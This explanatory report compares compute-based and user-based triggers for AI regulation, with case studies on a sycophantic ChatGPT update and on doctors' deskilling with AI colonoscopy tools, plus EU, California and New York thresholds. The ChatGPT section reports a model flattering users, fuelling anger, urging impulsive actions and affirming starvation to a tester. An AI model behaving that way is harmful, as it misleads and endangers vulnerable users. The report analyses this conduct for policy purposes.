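# Exposure-based and capability-based triggers for AI risk regulation

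## Capability, exposure and what a regulatory trigger does

A regulatory trigger is the measurable condition that makes a company subject to a legal duty, such as testing its product or reporting to an authority. The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad families of trigger. A capability-based trigger depends on what an AI model can do, or on a proxy for that, usually training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic used to make the model. An exposure-based trigger depends on how many people or institutions use a system or depend on it. The European Union has both kinds. Its AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, and its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, sets one of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

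Both types of trigger exist because not all harms depend equally on how widely a model is used. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if very few people have it. One that gives slightly wrong advice about medicines is hardly a public problem at a hundred conversations a day, but may be a serious one at a hundred million. Regulators cannot tell those two situations apart by measuring only the model, because the model is the same in both.

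### Why regulators use proxies

Harm is a bad trigger for a regulatory duty because the duty would then begin too late to prevent it. An estimate of risk would be better, but a new general-purpose technology has little history to base one on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives both reasons for using a proxy, which is a quantity that is easier to measure than risk and roughly rises and falls with it. One of its examples is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does.

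*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the choice of a threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Because most risks vary continuously, two nearly identical products can fall on opposite sides of any threshold.

A proxy has to track risk, but it should also give the same result whoever measures it. Someone outside the company should be able to check that result, since companies have a reason to stay under the threshold. A company may adjust the features that regulators measure to get a lighter classification, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls "risk hacking". Outsiders can in principle check training compute, because the firm that rents out the computers can confirm the total without seeing the model's design. In practice, regulators have relied on developers'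 own figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The number used as a trigger also has to be available by the time the duty applies. A duty to test a model before release is useless if it depends on a number that nobody knows until a year after release. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned design and the amount of data, but they can't estimate the number of users that way. In a first-pass ranking of possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rate the number of users as easy to measure and hard to evade, but unavailable before development and only sometimes available before deployment. They also rate its correlation with risk as high for some risks and low for others. More users mean more accidents and, to some extent, more misuse, but the number of users doesn't indicate the risk that someone steals a model before its release.

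Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties. A rough number can justify making a company notify the government or run an evaluation, but costly and definitive safety measures require a better proxy.

### What training compute counts

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, together with instructions for combining them. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly while the model processes large amounts of data. Each adjustment consists of additions and multiplications, mostly on numbers in a format called floating point. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them over the whole training process. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second.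 In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate, roughly a thousand of these processors would take a year to perform 10^25 operations.

The case for using compute to gauge risk rests on three correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute as a metric, still call it a very crude proxy for risk.

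A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, so it is the same whether the model has ten users or a billion. Each answer the model gives a user takes further computation, called inference, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing compute-threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study natural disasters have terms for this gap, because the size of a storm is a poor guide to the damage it does. *Determinants of Risk* (Cardona, van Aalst et al., 2012), a chapter in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, separates hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the possible future event that may do damage, such as a flood. Exposure is the people and things in the area where it may happen. Vulnerability is their propensity to suffer harm if it does. People must be exposed to a hazard to be vulnerable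 to it, but they can be exposed without being very vulnerable. For example, a household on a floodplain may not be very vulnerable if it has the means to adapt the building.

PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on the United Nations' disaster-risk portal, illustrates the point with two typhoons of the highest category that crossed the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Lekima had winds of around 240 kilometres an hour and affected no people or property. Haiyan had winds of 315 kilometres an hour, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. Haiyan's stronger winds may account for some of the difference, but most of it came from the people and property in its path.

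*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies the scheme to AI and writes it as an equation:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, since there are no units for computing the product. The formula is still useful because it shows three separate ways to make something safer. The owner of a chemical plant can switch to milder chemicals, build far from any town, or give the workers protective clothing. A longer version of the formula divides by the ability to cope, meaning how well people recover afterwards.

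The quantities that AI regulators might count fit into this scheme as follows.

| Factor | For a flood | For an AI system | Quantity to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Depth and frequency of the water | What the model can do | Training compute, as a proxy |
| Exposure | People and buildings on the floodplain | Who uses the system | Reach: the number of people or businesses that use it |
| Vulnerability | How badly they suffer when the water comes | What happens to users if it fails | Reliance: how much worse they perform without it |

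Substitutability, or how quickly and cheaply users could replace a provider that failed, also belongs in the last row, or under the ability to cope. An "exposure-based trigger" can depend on the second row, the third, or both, so it covers more than exposure in the disaster researchers' narrow sense.

The comparison is inexact in places. Capability and use increase each other, whereas a storm does not grow because more people live in its path. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to attract more users and heavier reliance, which makes training compute a weak proxy for use and reliance as well. Vulnerability also depends on the hazard. Cardona and colleagues note that a population may be vulnerable to hurricanes but not to landslides. Similarly, reliance describes only how badly users would fare if the AI disappeared. The harm they would suffer from bad advice may depend more on their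 age or health, or on whether they have anyone else to ask.

The rows also differ in how easy they are to measure. Exposure can mostly be measured by counting. For vulnerability, PreventionWeb's *Vulnerability* says that no single method exists. A legislator who wants a number by next year will choose a count of users over a measure of reliance, regardless of which matters more.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity and has no separate term for exposure. Gasiola and colleagues point out that "probability" is ambiguous until someone specifies the event, and the ambiguity is large for a mass-market product. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations and holds ten million conversations a day. The probability of a dangerous answer in any one conversation is 0.000001, regardless of exposure. For the service as a whole,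 the risk depends on exposure, which here is the number of conversations. The expected number of dangerous answers is ten a day, and the probability of at least one is above 99.99% if the conversations are independent.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

So far "harm" has meant something going wrong with a model or its answers. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this leaves out a good deal. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Misuse is when a person uses the technology to do harm, such as when a fraudster sends out fake video to trick people into giving up their passwords. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at how the technology can change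 a situation so that competent, well-meaning people make riskier choices, even if it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A country refrains from attacking partly because the other side has submarines and missiles that would survive the attack and could be used to strike back. If AI made those weapons much easier to find, a government in a crisis might fear losing its own and fire first, even if AI played no part in the fighting.

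The perspectives differ in whether one person behaving differently would change the risk. A more careful engineer makes the accident less likely, and a fraudster who gives up makes the misuse less likely. In the deterrence case, changing one person's behaviour leaves the risk roughly the same, because the pressure comes from the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than whatever started it.

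Structural harm, in these terms, arises from how AI changes incentives, skills or institutions, and not from one misuse or malfunction. The boundary between structural harm and accidents is unclear because an accident can also have structural causes. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, acknowledges that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

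The division has lasted in a modified form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", the last arising from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The term "systemic risk" has a different legal meaning in each of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and bank regulation. Some structural harms do not require widespread deployment. AI use by a handful of armed forces would be enough to upset nuclear deterrence, and the number of users would not reflect that risk.

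### Three harms that grow with use

Among the harms that do grow with use, there are three that people often run together, and each calls for a different number.

The simplest case is many individual harms added up. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls this collective harm and defines it as the sum of what the members of a group suffer. A biased face-recognition system harms each person it misidentifies, and the total rises with the number of people it scans. Each person's harm may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and many victims never learn of it. This is diffuse risk, which is spread over many people or uses, each bearing a small part, with no single damaging event. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* describes a similar concept from disaster research called extensive risk, which comes from frequent, low-severity events, as opposed to intensive risk, which comes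 from rare, severe ones. A count of users, or preferably of uses, tracks diffuse risk fairly well.

Institutions that depend on an AI provider can be harmed by losing access to its model, even if the model behaved well. For example, a hospital may build its record-keeping around one company's model, and then the model goes down or the company stops selling it. Counting users can badly understate this risk, since a provider with only twenty customers may still be critical if those customers are hospitals. The relevant measures are how much institutions rely on the model and how easily they could replace it.

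Change across a whole society is the hardest of the three to quantify. Smuha uses the term "societal harm" only for damage to an interest that everyone shares, beyond the sum of individual losses. If public officials rely on AI systems whose output they cannot assess, accountability for public decisions weakens for all citizens, including those whose own cases involved no AI. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes similar effects from lawful systems that rank, recommend and nudge. These effects build up gradually across a population and are difficult to link to a specific company or breach of law.

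One product can do all three. Suppose most large employers in a country screened job applications with the same model. It would wrongly reject some applicants, and those losses would add up. If the model failed one day, the employers could not hire that day. Over several years, applicants might all learn to write, and perhaps to plan their careers, in the way the model scores highly, which would affect even people who never applied to those employers.

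### Five questions for any trigger

Triggers based on operations, users and customer lists look hard to compare. Five questions put them on the same footing.

1. **What does the rule count?** "Users" might mean registered accounts, people who visit in a month, or businesses that build on the model. A person with two accounts is one user or two, depending on the definition.
2. **When does anyone know the number?** It may exist before training, at release, or only after millions of people have adopted the product. That limits which duties can still prevent anything.
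3. **Who can check it?** A regulator may have its own source, or a third party such as a cloud company may be able to confirm the figure. Otherwise the regulator has the company's word.
4. **What duty follows?** A company above the line may have to send a letter, assess its risks, or change the product. The heavier the duty, the more it matters that the number tracks the harm.
5. **Which harms escape?** Every proxy misses something, and what it misses depends on what it counts.

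Exposure-based triggers, like compute thresholds, can miss harmful systems. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) recounts how the Dutch tax agency used a simple risk-profiling algorithm to look for benefits fraud, which led to unjust debt collection and the separation of families. The algorithm needed only modest computing power, so it would have fallen far below any compute threshold. It would also have fallen below a user threshold, because its user was the tax agency and not the families it affected.

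## Two harms that came with use: a ChatGPT update and AI-assisted colonoscopy

If some harms depend on use rather than training compute, some products should have caused harm without any jump in the model's capabilities. Two possible cases are unusually well documented. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that spots growths in the bowel. Over the next few months, their doctors found fewer growths when working without the tool than they had before it was introduced. The evidence of harm is incomplete in both cases.

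### The update that flattered people

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry and received them.

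The change came from post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behavior depends largely on which signals are used and how they are weighted. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their clicks probably also made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused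 too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI tested the update before release, and the automated test results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and flattery tends to score well on tests of whether people like the answers. Although some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

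The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model can pass all these tests and still flatter people, since flattery requires no new ability.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully withdrawn about five days after its first release.

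ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. OpenAI gave the same number in its first post about the withdrawal, preserved by Longterm Wiki, but did not say how many of those users had used the faulty version. Some would not have opened ChatGPT in those five days and some would have chosen another model, so the number was below 500 million, though it could easily have been in the hundreds of millions.

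### Would a compute threshold have noticed?

Leaving aside any special provisions for modified models, a compute threshold would probably have put GPT-4o under the same duties before and after the update. OpenAI has not published the update's training compute, but post-training that adjusts a finished model's personality normally adds little to the total. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and an update adds 1%. The new total is 2.02 × 10^25, so the model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 both before and after the update. If it had started at half the threshold, it would have stayed below.

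That is only a partial objection to compute thresholds, because a company already over the threshold could have a standing duty to test every update. But the duty would have to cover more than dangerous capabilities, since tests for those would have missed this problem, just as OpenAI's own tests did.

The update would not have triggered a user threshold either, because ChatGPT had roughly the same number of users that week as the week before. But the number of users does indicate how many people a mistake will reach. ChatGPT's 500 million users are a good argument for requiring a sycophancy test before each update, however minor. OpenAI itself concluded that no launch is really "small", and promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release.

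The extent of the harm from the update is unknown. OpenAI described behaviour that could be dangerous to some users, but did not report how many people acted on bad advice or became more unwell. The episode is good evidence that a small change can spread a bad behaviour widely in a few days, but much weaker evidence about injuries.

### Multiplying a rate by the number of users

Six months later, OpenAI published numbers on the users for whom a flattering chatbot might be most dangerous. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

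These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of users. Digital Watch gives 800 million weekly users for October 2025, the month of the estimates. The estimate for psychosis or mania is 0.07%, which is 560,000 people a week. The other entries in the table use the same calculation. By December 2026, OpenAI's reported number of users had risen to 1.2 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

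| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | With 800 million users (October 2025) | With 1.2 billion users (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same since October 2025, which may be wrong. OpenAI warned at the time that they could change materially as its methods and users changed. One person can also show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The user numbers have a similar problem. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a study that people with several accounts or devices can appear more than once.

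Detection errors may matter more than any of this. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag about 10,000 who are healthy. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, but it did not publish how many flagged users were false alarms.

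**The table shows rates among users, and not harm that ChatGPT caused.** Many people had psychosis or suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some of them now use ChatGPT, as they use telephones and search engines. Some may be better off for it, if ChatGPT directs them to a crisis line. An estimate of the harm from bad answers would need several more numbers:

$$\text{Harm from bad answers} = N \times p \times q \times h$$

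*N* is the number of users, *p* is the share who are in distress, *q* is the average number of bad answers each of them receives, and *h* is the extra harm a bad answer does compared with what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI has published *N*, an estimate of *p*, and only relative changes in a measure similar to *q*. It has published nothing on *h*.

The changes in *q* could outweigh growth in the number of users. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. If that improvement lasted and nothing else changed, the growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion users would multiply the number of bad answers by 1.5 and the update would multiply it by 0.35, leaving about half as many as before (1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525). However, the standards are OpenAI's own, and clinicians who graded the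 answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

A user threshold depends only on *N*. It can identify a service where a small error rate would affect many people, but it can't show whether that rate is rising or falling.

### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Unlike the ChatGPT case, the colonoscopy case has a standard measure of how well people perform. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for adenomas, which are growths that may turn into cancer, and usually removes them. The standard measure is the doctor's adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

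AI tools for colonoscopy mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. They are narrow image-recognition products, and their training compute is almost certainly far below any threshold meant for general-purpose models. They seem to help. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that they raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to the same doctors when the tool is off. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial, and then had it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers used past records to compare examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those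 in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool's arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the fall, about six in every hundred patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

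On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. That is also below the original 28.4%, although this smaller gap could be due to chance. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, per examination in both periods.

The number of examinations also rose during the study period, from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that busier and more tired doctors might have found less. He also pointed to changes in working practices that the study did not measure, and doubted that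 someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, as opposed to changing habits.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the two groups of patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period, but the adjustment did not include workload. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study had no comparison group of clinics with the same rush of patients but no AI, which would have helped show whether AI caused the fall.

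In their published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said it was designed to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies did not find the same fall

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors, six of them experienced, performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

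The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced.

This does not rule out a fall. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio comparing the period after the AI's removal with the period before runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end, a rate of 28.3% would have dropped to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. They also had about a year and a half more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

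Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once the help is gone for good.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 doctors at one centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors switched between working with and without it, much as the Polish doctors did, but for three years. The final comparison included 4,712 examinations. Detection without the AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved.

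The Japanese study has problems too. The team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out, and ordinary improvement over three years could conceal a loss of skill. The AI's effect while it was on is also disputed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some unrecorded way, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and AI mostly helps with small growths.

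*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. That result is a serious warning because it came from real patients and experienced doctors, but it does not yet establish that using AI causes skill loss.

### Measuring reliance by taking the AI away

Whatever the answer about skill, the method is useful for regulation. The direct way to measure reliance is to withdraw the AI and see how much worse people perform. Measuring loss of skill means comparing how people perform without the AI now with how they performed before they ever had it. The results from Poland and Norway include both measurements.

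| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off, after using it | Reliance: drop when AI is off | Skill loss: drop since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 2.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 3.2 points | −4.4 points |

A negative number means there was no drop. The differences are not adjusted for patients' age or anything else, and the measures differed slightly between the two countries. Most of the differences, including the Polish one of 2.9 points, are small enough to be due to chance.

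The less experienced Norwegian doctors show why the two columns need to be separate. They performed somewhat worse when they lost access to the AI, but no worse than when they started. A hospital with many such doctors would have a problem if its AI failed, even though nobody had lost any skill. In the Science Media Centre collection, Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, raised the more serious possibility that if doctors do lose skill, a cyberattack that disabled the AI could leave patients worse off than before the hospital bought it.

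Counting users would not reveal these harms. The Polish study had 19 users of the AI, and that number would have been the same if they had improved by six points instead of getting six points worse.

A withdrawal test takes a lot of work. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%, and their trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025. Measuring loss of skill also requires results from before the AI arrived, and nobody can collect those once everyone is using it. Reliance is easier to measure after adoption, because a hospital can still switch the AI off on randomly chosen days. But if the AI is helping, patients may get a worse examination on those days.

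Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, proposed that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. They consider it reasonable for doctors to practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, provided that the hospital preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads.

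This would be much harder to do for a general chatbot. Doctors already record a detection rate for colonoscopy, and that rate predicts cancer. People use ChatGPT for letters, homework, legal questions and company, and no single number would measure how well they manage all of those without it.

### Does more use mean proportionally more harm?

"More use" can mean more people or more use by each person. If a product stays the same and its new users are similar to its existing ones, harms to individuals should rise roughly in proportion to the number of users. The calculation with OpenAI's estimates assumes this proportionality, so it cannot be evidence for it. In practice, later users may be more or less vulnerable than early ones, and the product does change.

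There is some evidence that as a person uses a chatbot more, risk can rise faster than use. OpenAI tested its models on long conversations in which a user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. As the conversations got longer, its October 2025 model remained safe more reliably than earlier models did. With the earlier models, then, a hundred messages in one conversation may have been more dangerous than a hundred messages spread over twenty conversations. OpenAI chose scenarios in which the models were likely to fail, so the tests do not show how often they failed in practice. A weekly user count would not capture the difference, since someone who asks for one recipe and someone who talks to ChatGPT all night each count as one user.

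The benefits of AI can also fall as use goes up. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* compared doctors' first three procedures of the day with their later ones, using 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. With AI, the detection rate was 49.9% in the first three procedures and 39.9% afterwards. Without AI, it was about 40% throughout. Doctors may have lost the benefit of AI in later procedures because they had grown tired of its alerts, but patients were no worse off than they would have been without it.

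None of these colonoscopy studies produced a curve showing how much doctors' skills decline as they use AI for a larger share of their work. In the Polish centres, the AI was on for 734 of the 1,382 later examinations (53%), but the researchers did not compare doctors who had used it more with those who had used it less. In *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026) grouped seven Australian doctors by how often nurses remembered them using AI, but did not test the doctors with the AI off.

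The missing measurement matters because many doctors now use AI more heavily than the Polish doctors did. About three-quarters of 124 endoscopists surveyed in US veterans' hospitals said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A quarter worried about relying on it too much.

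Wider use may also prevent harm. A US conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network compared colonoscopy patients from before and after AI came into use. Between 6 and 36 months after the procedure, 0.21% of the earlier patients had developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.11% of the later ones. Other improvements in care could explain part of that difference. If even some of the difference is due to AI, a rule that made hospitals reluctant to adopt these tools could lead to more deaths than it prevented. In that case, requiring doctors to be tested with the AI off would be a better response to heavy use than limiting use.

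## Training-compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

The main laws on advanced AI models use training compute, rather than the number of users, as their initial trigger. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 and reserve the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The EU's threshold

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Every provider of such a model has some duties, including on copyright, but providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have many more. "Systemic risk" here means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from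 the most capable models.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Testing every model would be slow, so the article adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has these capabilities.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company planning a model that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, even if training has not begun. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run, because committing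 that much hardware requires planning. Such early notice may be of limited use for judging risk, since there is no trained model to test.

The company may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must show this from the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk, and the company must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

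The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, require changes, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before those powers began, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

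None of this depends on whether anyone uses the model. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model a company never releases may fall under the Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria that include the number of users.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems among other changes, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets this threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes that necessary. In February, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*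 (2026), but not work on the criteria for designating models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

### California, New York and Congress

*California SB 53* (2025) uses two triggers, training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

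New York's RAISE Act now has the same two tests. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

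| Duty | More than 10^26 operations | Also more than $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information about each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Same |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |

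The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for processors. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have been the stricter one, and the gap would have widened as computing got cheaper. The original also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, that is, by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The amended definition has neither the cost condition nor the distillation clause. The amendments also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million,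 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

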